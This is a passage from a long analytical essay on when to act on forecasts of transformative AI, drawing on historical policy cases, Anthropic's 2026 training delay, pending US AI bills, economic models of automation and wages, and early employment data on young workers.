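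The case gives some idea of the lead time for the economic changes that worry Vardi. A similar law passed today would take full effect in about 2070. However, Congress chose that pace to be kind, and could have moved faster by giving people less warning. Congress acted because a fund would run dry within months, and it solved the distant problem largely because the two came up together.

### The ozone layer

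In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and break apart in ultraviolet light. The chlorine this released would destroy ozone, which shields life from that light. They based the warning on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, without any measurements of ozone loss.

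The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but there was no international treaty to limit them until 1987. Before then, the forecasts moved about as much as forecasts of AI have. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at around 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. A government waiting for the forecasts to settle would have concluded in 1984 that the danger was fading. The following year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. None of the forecasts had included this, because the models left out reactions on icy clouds in the polar winter.

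Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it only required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, which would not have been enough. But it also required them to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. In 1990 they agreed to stop production by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries got an extra ten years and a fund to help with the cost.

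The main burden fell on chemical companies and their customers, who found substitutes more easily than the companies had predicted. Some of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which is the sort of mistake that people who favor waiting expect from early rules. Governments addressed it in 2016 by amending the treaty again to cut those substitutes back. Keeping CFCs until a perfect replacement existed would have helped no one.

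Waiting would have done lasting harm because the most common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years. The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projects that, if countries keep to the treaty, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Many of the people it protects were not yet born when Molina and Rowland published.

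### China's one-child policy

In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced the policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who applied the mathematics of control systems to population. Song's group projected births and deaths a hundred years ahead. They calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people in 2080 if women went on having three children each, and about 2.1 billion if they had 2.3.

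The arithmetic was sound, but the result depended almost entirely on the fertility rate, which the group held fixed for a century. Lowering the assumed rate by 0.7 children per woman halved the projected population for 2080. Nobody had a good reason to expect the rate to stay at three, or at any other number, because fertility in China had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion and began to fall in 2022.

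Officials enforced the policy with fines, compulsory sterilization and forced abortion. In 1983 alone, the health ministry recorded about 20 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions. Many families used ultrasound and abortion to make sure their one permitted child was a boy. By the 2010 census, there were about 118 boys for every 100 girls among newborns, compared with a natural figure of about 105. The government later credited the policy with preventing 400 million births. Many demographers reject that figure, because most of the fall in fertility came before 1980 and birth rates also dropped in neighboring countries without such a rule.

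The open letter contained a version of the objection from distance. It acknowledged that some comrades feared an aging population and a shortage of workers, but replied that aging would not appear for at least forty years, which left plenty of time to prepare. Forty years later, the 2020 census found that 13.5 percent of the population was 65 or older, up from less than 5 percent. The government had done little to prepare. The letter had suggested that a different policy would be possible in thirty years, but the government waited 35, partly because a large bureaucracy had grown up around birth targets and fines. When the government allowed two children, and then three, births did not recover.

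### Forecasts, reversibility and who paid

| | Forecast | Could later people change course? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, 1983 | A count of people already alive | Yes, by an ordinary law, for 20 years before it began | Workers aged 45 and under, and people too young to vote |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | A chemical process confirmed by measurement | Yes, through regular reviews | Mostly chemical companies and customers in rich countries |
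| One-child policy, 1980 | A century of births at a fixed rate | Officially yes, but not for those it had harmed | Families, above all women and girls |

All three cases began with a forecast reaching decades ahead, so acting early cannot explain why the Chinese policy was a disaster. The size of the numerical errors cannot explain it either. The ozone forecasts varied by a factor of five or more and failed to predict the Antarctic hole, yet the treaty succeeded because the chemistry was right and governments could tighten the limits as they learned. Song's projections gave precise figures for a quantity that millions of couples were free to change.

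Reversibility seems to matter most. When the government relaxed the rules for some rural families in 1984, a woman who had already been sterilized still could not have the child she wanted. The people who raised the retirement age also made mistakes, but their successors could have corrected them. The same test has to apply to doing nothing. CFCs released in 1980 are still in the air, so in that case delay was the irreversible choice.

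Who bears the burden is a less reliable guide. Congress placed the burden of the higher retirement age on younger people who had little say, but it was moderate and came with long notice, and most of them have accepted it. The Chinese government imposed an enormous burden on people who could neither vote against it nor refuse. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and someone else might have chosen different ones. But they show that a sceptic who cites a failure of long-range planning should say which feature made it fail and whether the AI proposal in question shares it.

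Forecasts of AI are less reliable than the 1983 count of future pensioners. The dates they give are closer to Song's projections in one respect, since they extend a trend that companies and governments can change. Such forecasts are probably best used to justify measures that people can tighten or drop, and whose burden falls on those who can bear it. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would need a much better forecast than anyone has. So would a decision to build it as fast as possible, because if that led to human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

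### Anthropic's delay

AI companies have begun to make decisions of this kind. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It will last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said the main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

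The decision does well on two of the tests that the historical cases suggest. Anthropic can resume training whenever it likes, and it bears most of the burden itself. The decision also protects against something irreversible, because a company cannot get stolen weights back. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post were suspicious. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. But another reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a large sacrifice if the decision were only for show.

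The six-week delay does very little to postpone danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic is continuing its other research. However, the estimate does not measure whether the delay achieves the purpose Amodei gave for it. If six weeks are enough to secure the next model's weights, the delay will have achieved much of that purpose even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it.

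Amodei also proposed a stronger measure, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of such waits if they began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and 14-day waits, kept up throughout, would delay it by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the group's forecasting model, in which a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The effect is so small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same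 forecasting model.

Whether a few months are worth much depends on the lead time for making AI safe, and the two sides disagree widely about how long that is. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began the discussion, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the work needs many years. If he is right, and if transformative AI is as close as his group expects, then by Russell's subtraction the latest safe start has already passed, and only a much longer slowdown could make up the time.

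The AI Futures Project recommends roughly this. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Both sides think it is late to start acting.

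People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can agree more easily on preparing to slow down than on slowing down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Such tools would be useful in 2028 or in 2045, and governments would remain free not to use them. Ord made a similar recommendation in 2014, when he argued that nearsightedness is least of a problem for resources with many possible uses.

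### The bills in Congress

Laws take longer to put in place than company decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. The US record in 2026 fits this comparison. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September, and on the 29th he signed a voluntary accord with AI executives on the safety of their most advanced models.

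There are now three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
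- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in ways they did not intend. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a draft about two weeks later. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

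Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, and on that forecast the rules would take effect after the event they are meant to control. Ord's range implies a less than 10 percent chance that transformative AI comes before July 2028. For somebody who expects it in 2050, an 18-month wait makes almost no difference. The bill could therefore take effect far too late or well ahead of time, but the chance that transformative AI is far off is a poor reason to vote against it, since Congress would then have more time to find and fix the bill's mistakes.

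The draft partly allows for an early date. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt development by emergency order, while the inspectors and standards would come later. Ord advises this combination of quick and slow measures for someone who does not know the date. However, an official could stop a company's work before the government had the expertise to judge whether the danger was real, a risk the ozone treaty avoided. Such an order would be reversible, though, and the developer would be the first to bear its cost.

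The case for waiting is strongest for the details of regulation. A law that fixed today's tests or measure of computing power would probably be obsolete within a few years. The case is much weaker for hiring inspectors, giving them access to the companies and requiring them to revise the standards, because governments learn what better rules would look like by taking those steps. Changes to taxes, ownership and schooling could take much longer than 18 months, so it matters to start on them early even if transformative AI arrives late.

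## What economic models say about work at mid-century

In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off by 2030, and that his generation's grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States reached that range well before 2030, but a full-time job still takes about 40 hours a week, which is less than in 1930 but far more than he predicted.

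Brundage (2015), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, repeats three explanations from Robert and Edward Skidelsky, a historian and a philosopher, for why people went on offering their labor. People enjoy some kinds of work, they feel social and economic pressure to do it, and their wants keep growing. These explanations don't show that employers will go on wanting that labor. Keynes expected people to work less because they had enough, whereas Vardi fears that machines will do the work for less money. If human wants are endless, there will always be more work to do, but machines may do it.

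### Why automation can raise wages or lower them

When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it, which pushes wages down. But the machine also makes production cheaper, so people can afford more of everything, and demand rises for the tasks that machines can't do. Higher profits encourage investment, which gives workers more equipment. New kinds of work appear too. Over the past two centuries, the forces that raise wages have been stronger.

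Vardi (2016), in *Humans, machines, and the future of work*, doubted that progress would keep creating new jobs for people. He cited a finding that only 0.5 percent of American workers in 2010 were in industries that had not existed in 2000. That figure excludes new work inside old industries, such as a hospital's first data analyst. His comparison with horses is a better argument. He imagined two horses talking in the early twentieth century, one worried about cars and the other confident that progress would create new jobs for horses. Horse employment peaked in 1915, even though demand for transport grew enormously afterward. However, horses could do only a few things, while displaced workers have so far found other tasks, and future wages depend largely on whether those tasks run out.

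### A model of the transition to AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out what would happen to wages if machines learned to do more and more tasks, and perhaps all of them. They divide work into tasks so small that the tasks themselves never change, such as adding two numbers or recognizing the expression on a student's face. They make four main assumptions:

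- Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises steadily as computing power grows.
- On those tasks, a unit of capital (machines and the computing power to run them) does the same work as a unit of labor. Only people can do the rest.
- A large amount of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.
- Workers earn what one more worker would add to output.

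Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the capital per worker and A the general level of productivity. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output per worker is

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]

and the wage is

w = A(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

They start with Φ at 61 percent and K at 4.6, which gives workers 66 percent of all income. The table shows what the formulas imply as machines learn more tasks, counting output and wages at the start as 100:

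| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, same capital | Wage, same capital | Wage, twice the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 131 | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 131 | 36 | 36 |

Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. In their model, if investment stays flat, wages fall by more than half by the time machines can do 80 percent of tasks, even though output rises by nearly a third. Workers crowd into the remaining human tasks until an additional worker there adds little. With twice as much capital, wages would instead end up 19 percent above where they started.

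The formulas stop applying when Φ reaches K/(K + 1), which is 82 percent with the original capital. At that point, there are so many workers for the human tasks that some go back to tasks machines can do, for what it would cost to use a machine instead. So wages can fall to their minimum while almost a fifth of tasks still need people. Once machines can do every task, wages stay at that minimum however much people invest.

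Korinek and Suh simulated four futures, in which people choose how much to save:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, forever | Rise along with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
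| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

These scenarios have no probabilities attached. The figures of 5 and 20 years come from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. If the baseline AGI scenario began today, it would end in 2046, when a child born this year would be 20 and looking for work.

The results depend mostly on whether human work has a long tail of ever harder tasks, which nobody has measured. Korinek and Suh suggest that it may not, because a human brain can do only so much computation. They also regard new occupations as new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, reads, writes and evaluates, as people did long before chatbots. A new job therefore protects wages only if it includes something machines can't do.

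Other results depend more on the model's assumptions. In both AGI scenarios the economy ends up growing at 18 percent a year, but this follows from assuming that each unit of capital yields half a unit of output every year. If the model includes a natural resource in fixed supply that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years and then fall to the level of machines' earnings, even under business as usual. Wages can recover after a collapse if machines speed up research, because everything becomes more productive.

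Restrepo's conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) sounds much more optimistic. He also assumes that AI will be able to do all valuable work, and he finds that workers' share of income shrinks toward zero while their total wages never fall below the level before AGI. He reasons that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. But people in his starting economy work without any capital. Workers today rely on machines and buildings, which they would have to take with them, and AI companies might outbid them for these. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker with no capital earns exactly the floor wage, 64 percent below the starting wage, so the two results are compatible. Restrepo says that his guarantee fails if production needs other scarce resources.

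### When the hardest tasks hold growth back

Other economists think the tasks that still need humans will slow growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. If a house needs both a design and a roof, unlimited free designs will not get more houses built than roofers can finish. Suppose AI could instantly do unlimited amounts of the tasks that now account for half of workers' pay, or a third of GDP. Under Jones and Tonetti's preferred estimate of how easily tasks substitute for one another, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Under a much higher estimate, it would more than triple. The result depends heavily on this substitutability, which is hard to measure.

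Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that most productivity growth in American business since 1950 came from handing more tasks to machines. To find out which tasks firms had automated and when, they asked ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improved in business as a whole would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

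They then project the model forward in two versions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second version starts from growth of 4.2 percent, well above the 2.4 percent a year that the United States averaged from 2021 to 2025.

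Workers' share of income depends heavily on whether automation is full or almost full. If machines eventually do everything, the owners of capital receive all income, but if a few essential tasks always need people, labor's share eventually approaches 100 percent, because machines make everything else so abundant that only human work is scarce. In the slower version, growth is nearly the same in both cases for 75 years, so a government that relies on growth figures to predict wages could be waiting until today's children have retired.

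Critics from the AI world object mainly to the predicted pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Slow growth could still be dangerous. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring some dangers forward, since someone who uses AI to break a single essential link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

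Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gives a much lower estimate than any of these. He expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or less than 1 percent over a decade, because most of the tasks it can affect are of low value or still too hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got a figure ten times as high. Both estimates cover only the next decade and start from what AI could do around 2024, so they provide good reason to doubt an economic boom by 2030 but little evidence about 2045.

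### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described three levels AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an expert five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent.

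The table gives median forecasts for the United States in 2050. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62 percent.

| Group | Yearly growth, overall forecast | Yearly growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
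| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the fall in participation comes from an aging population. Economists expect participation of 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow, so rapid progress accounts for about 4 percentage points of the fall, which Karger and colleagues translate into roughly 10 million jobs. They also found considerable uncertainty around the medians. Pooling the economists' answers gives about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

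Economists also expect the gains to be uneven. In the rapid scenario, the richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of wealth in 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023, and labor's share of output would fall from 55 to 45 percent. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would be 25 percent larger than in the overall forecast, yet the economists expect median household income to be only 7 percent higher, at about $100,000. Total pay would still be about 13 percent higher than in the overall forecast, because workers would receive 45 percent of a larger economy instead of 50 percent of a smaller one.

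These answers do not refute Korinek and Suh, because even the rapid scenario leaves some tasks to people. The economists explained their caution mostly by noting that electricity and computers took decades to change the economy. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly traces the dispute between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

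The sample is also a reason for some caution. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group that Karger and colleagues had recruited for being well known, although Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, calls the economists "leading". Those who took part had published less in top journals than those invited. Weighting the answers for experience and region made little difference.

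### Decisions that take decades to pay off

Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that policy should be able to adapt, because the possible futures differ so starkly. A government can change an interest rate in an afternoon, but education and pensions are harder to adapt. Educating a workforce or building up a pension fund takes a generation, so people have to make these decisions long before they know which future they are in.

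**Schooling and occupation.** Korinek and Suh extended their model to workers of different skill levels. Once machines surpass a worker's skill level, all the training that made the worker more productive loses its value, so the most highly trained have the most to lose. This favors broad skills and cheap retraining over long, expensive preparation for a single career. But it assumes that some human tasks remain, since what anyone studied makes no difference after full automation.

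No model identifies which tasks will last. Economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 percent of the labor force to 57 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, while the public expects them to shrink to 42 percent. Economists' predictions about which of 43 groups of occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to a standard measure of each group's exposure to AI. A parent choosing a school should probably not rely on anyone's list of safe jobs. The economists' favorite policy was support for retraining, which 72 percent favored, although some doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved.

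A government that relies on taxing wages has a problem if labor's share of income falls. A 20 percent wage tax raises 11 percent of GDP when labor's share is 55 percent, and 9 percent when it is 45 percent. Under the economists' forecasts this is manageable, because faster growth means the tax still brings in more dollars. In Restrepo's model, the wage tax eventually raises almost nothing as a share of GDP.

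The obvious remedy is to tax capital more, but the effect on workers depends on timing. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment keeps wages up while some tasks still need people, so a heavy tax on it could hurt the workers it was meant to help. After full automation, investment no longer affects wages, so that objection no longer applies. Capital can also move abroad to avoid the tax. A reasonable first step would be to remove the tax advantage machines have over workers, since existing tax systems let firms deduct the cost of automation while taxing the labor it replaces.

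The decision about **who owns capital** affects the outcome most. When machines take over all tasks in the table above, a worker who owns no capital loses 64 percent of their income. A worker who owns an average share of the capital ends up 31 percent better off, because they receive an average share of everything the economy produces. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns, or paying a universal income.

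Wide ownership is also useful if AI disappoints, since savings are worth having in any future, but it is hard to give people enough. Under a 2025 law, the American government puts $1,000 into an investment account for children born from 2025 through 2028 whose parents open one. At 5 percent a year above inflation, this grows to about $2,500 by the time the child is 19, which would replace a few weeks' wages. Building an endowment large enough to live on would take much bigger contributions, and would mean either starting early or waiting for AI to make the country richer.

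Korinek and Suh also examine holding back automation, for instance by reserving some jobs for people. A government that wanted only to maximize wage growth would start in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages would then keep rising, but the country would eventually give up nearly all the output it could have had. If most people owned capital, that loss would be hard to justify.

Public pensions in the United States depend on a payroll tax of 12.4 percent, split between workers and employers. If labor's share of GDP falls from 55 to 45 percent, the rate would have to rise to about 15 percent to raise the same share of GDP. This figure is rough because the tax does not cover all earnings, and a richer country might not need to spend the same share of its income on pensions. A pension fund that owned shares would be better protected, since it would gain from the same change that reduced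 payroll tax revenue.

In 1983, Congress raised the age at which people can claim a full pension. That works if there are jobs for people in their late sixties. If fewer people work because employers no longer want them, a higher pension age saves money mainly by leaving older people poorer. No one yet knows which will be true in 2050, and that uncertainty is a reason to let pension ages adjust to employment as well as to life expectancy.

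### Whether a life without work would be worse

Vardi thinks a life without work might be worse even if everyone had enough money. In *Humans, machines, and the future of work* he recalls a 1904 play by Theodor Herzl about a man who learns to make flour without growing wheat, with disastrous effects on a society that no longer needs to work. In his post for Communications of the ACM he asks what would drive human progress once people had escaped toil, since the wish to escape it has driven so much of that progress. Restrepo adds that work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that after AGI the same loss would hardly affect it.

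Evidence suggests that losing work harms people in ways that lost income doesn't explain. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, and found that people borrowed fewer library books and withdrew from village life, even though they had far more free time. They were very poor, which could account for some of this. But later surveys in many countries have found that unemployed people are much less satisfied with life than their loss of income would predict.

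But unemployment may be a poor guide to a world where hardly anyone works. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their days changed very little. They were no longer expected to have a job, which suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation. The expectation might fade if machines did most of the work, but perhaps slowly enough to leave one or two generations feeling useless.

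The forecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect little change. On a scale from 0 to 10, economists put average life satisfaction in 2050 at 6.5 if AI progress is rapid and 6.7 if it is slow, while superforecasters put it at 7.0 in every case. But they pictured a country where more than half of adults still work, so their answers hardly test Vardi's fear.

A 2019 British study by Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues suggests a way to reduce the harm. People who moved from no paid work to about eight hours a week had better mental health, and working longer brought no further improvement. If that holds more generally, sharing out a shrinking amount of work could preserve much of what people get from it besides pay. Keynes thought most people would need to do some work to be content, and he proposed a 15-hour week to spread the remaining work.

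## What employment records and AI incidents show so far

If machines were starting to take over people's work, payroll records should show it long before 2045. Vardi believes the harm has already begun, and economists have been looking for it since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few of them think AI has reduced total employment so far, but they disagree about whether it has made a first office job harder to get.

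### Young workers in American payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of the work that a language model could greatly speed up, and divided them into five groups. Then they compared how many people aged 22 to 25 worked in each group.

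Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at that age fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have gone from 100 young workers to 110, but they went to 89:

1 − 89 / 110 = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025, so it is still growing. These young people will be in their early forties in 2045.

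Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed occupations grew by 4 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people, at much the same base pay, rather than dismissing them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, with no such pattern where they mostly use it for help. That is what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, though the researchers do not claim that AI caused the fall.

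They also checked whether other differences between occupations could explain it. The table shows how far employment growth for ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind the least exposed fifth, in percentage points:

| Allowing for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

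After all three adjustments, the gap could be due to chance. The adjustment for education makes the most difference, and there are two possible explanations. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would hurt them most in jobs that need a degree. Or language models may be good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. We can't tell which is right from these records, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth employs many graduates.

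ADP's customers are larger than the average firm and have more exposed jobs, so the 19 percent figure may well be too high for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly on education, health care and public administration.

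*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government employment records, also found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the industries most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Employment in this age group stayed stable in less exposed industries.

### Danish workers and national totals

American payroll records do not show which firms have adopted AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a Danish survey to find this out, which Statistics Denmark allowed to be linked to official records of everyone's pay and hours. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the survey. They worked in 11 occupations where AI should have an early effect, such as software development, accounting and customer support. The paper compares how earnings and hours changed for people who used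 chatbots and for similar people who didn't.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Lack of use among Danish workers does not explain this result. Where employers encouraged chatbots and provided both the tools and training, 93 percent of workers had used them and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and 97.7 percent of users said that chatbots had made no difference to their pay.

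Young people's employment fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates allow for a drop in young workers' share of employment of at most a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which make up 43 percent of the total. AI adoption could then account for at most

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14

of a percentage point, when the whole fall was about 0.6. So employers who adopted AI explain less than a quarter of the Danish decline, and perhaps none of it.

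This is good evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. It is weaker evidence about what has happened since, because the Danish records end in December 2024. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that, with controls for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the American decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024. The Danish method would also miss employers who stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work next year. It is unclear how common this is. In an experiment described in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans accordingly.

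Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, examined how the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation should have shrunk the share of people in the most threatened jobs, but they found broad stability.

The Yale result sounds like a contradiction of the Stanford one, but both can be true. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the workers in the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. A fall of 11 percent among those workers comes to

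0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 = 0.006

or at most 0.6 percent of all employment, spread over three and a half years. A study of the whole workforce could easily miss a change of that size, even though it would matter a good deal to a 23-year-old looking for work.

### Interest rates and the hiring boom

In March 2022, the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue from this timing in *Looking for the Ladder* that higher borrowing costs, rather than AI, explain most of what the Stanford group found. They add that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, sectors they regard as especially sensitive to the cost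 of capital. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer, but that does not affect the dates.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. In an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because everyone gets a year older and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds. Older groups would stay the same size, because younger colleagues move up into them.

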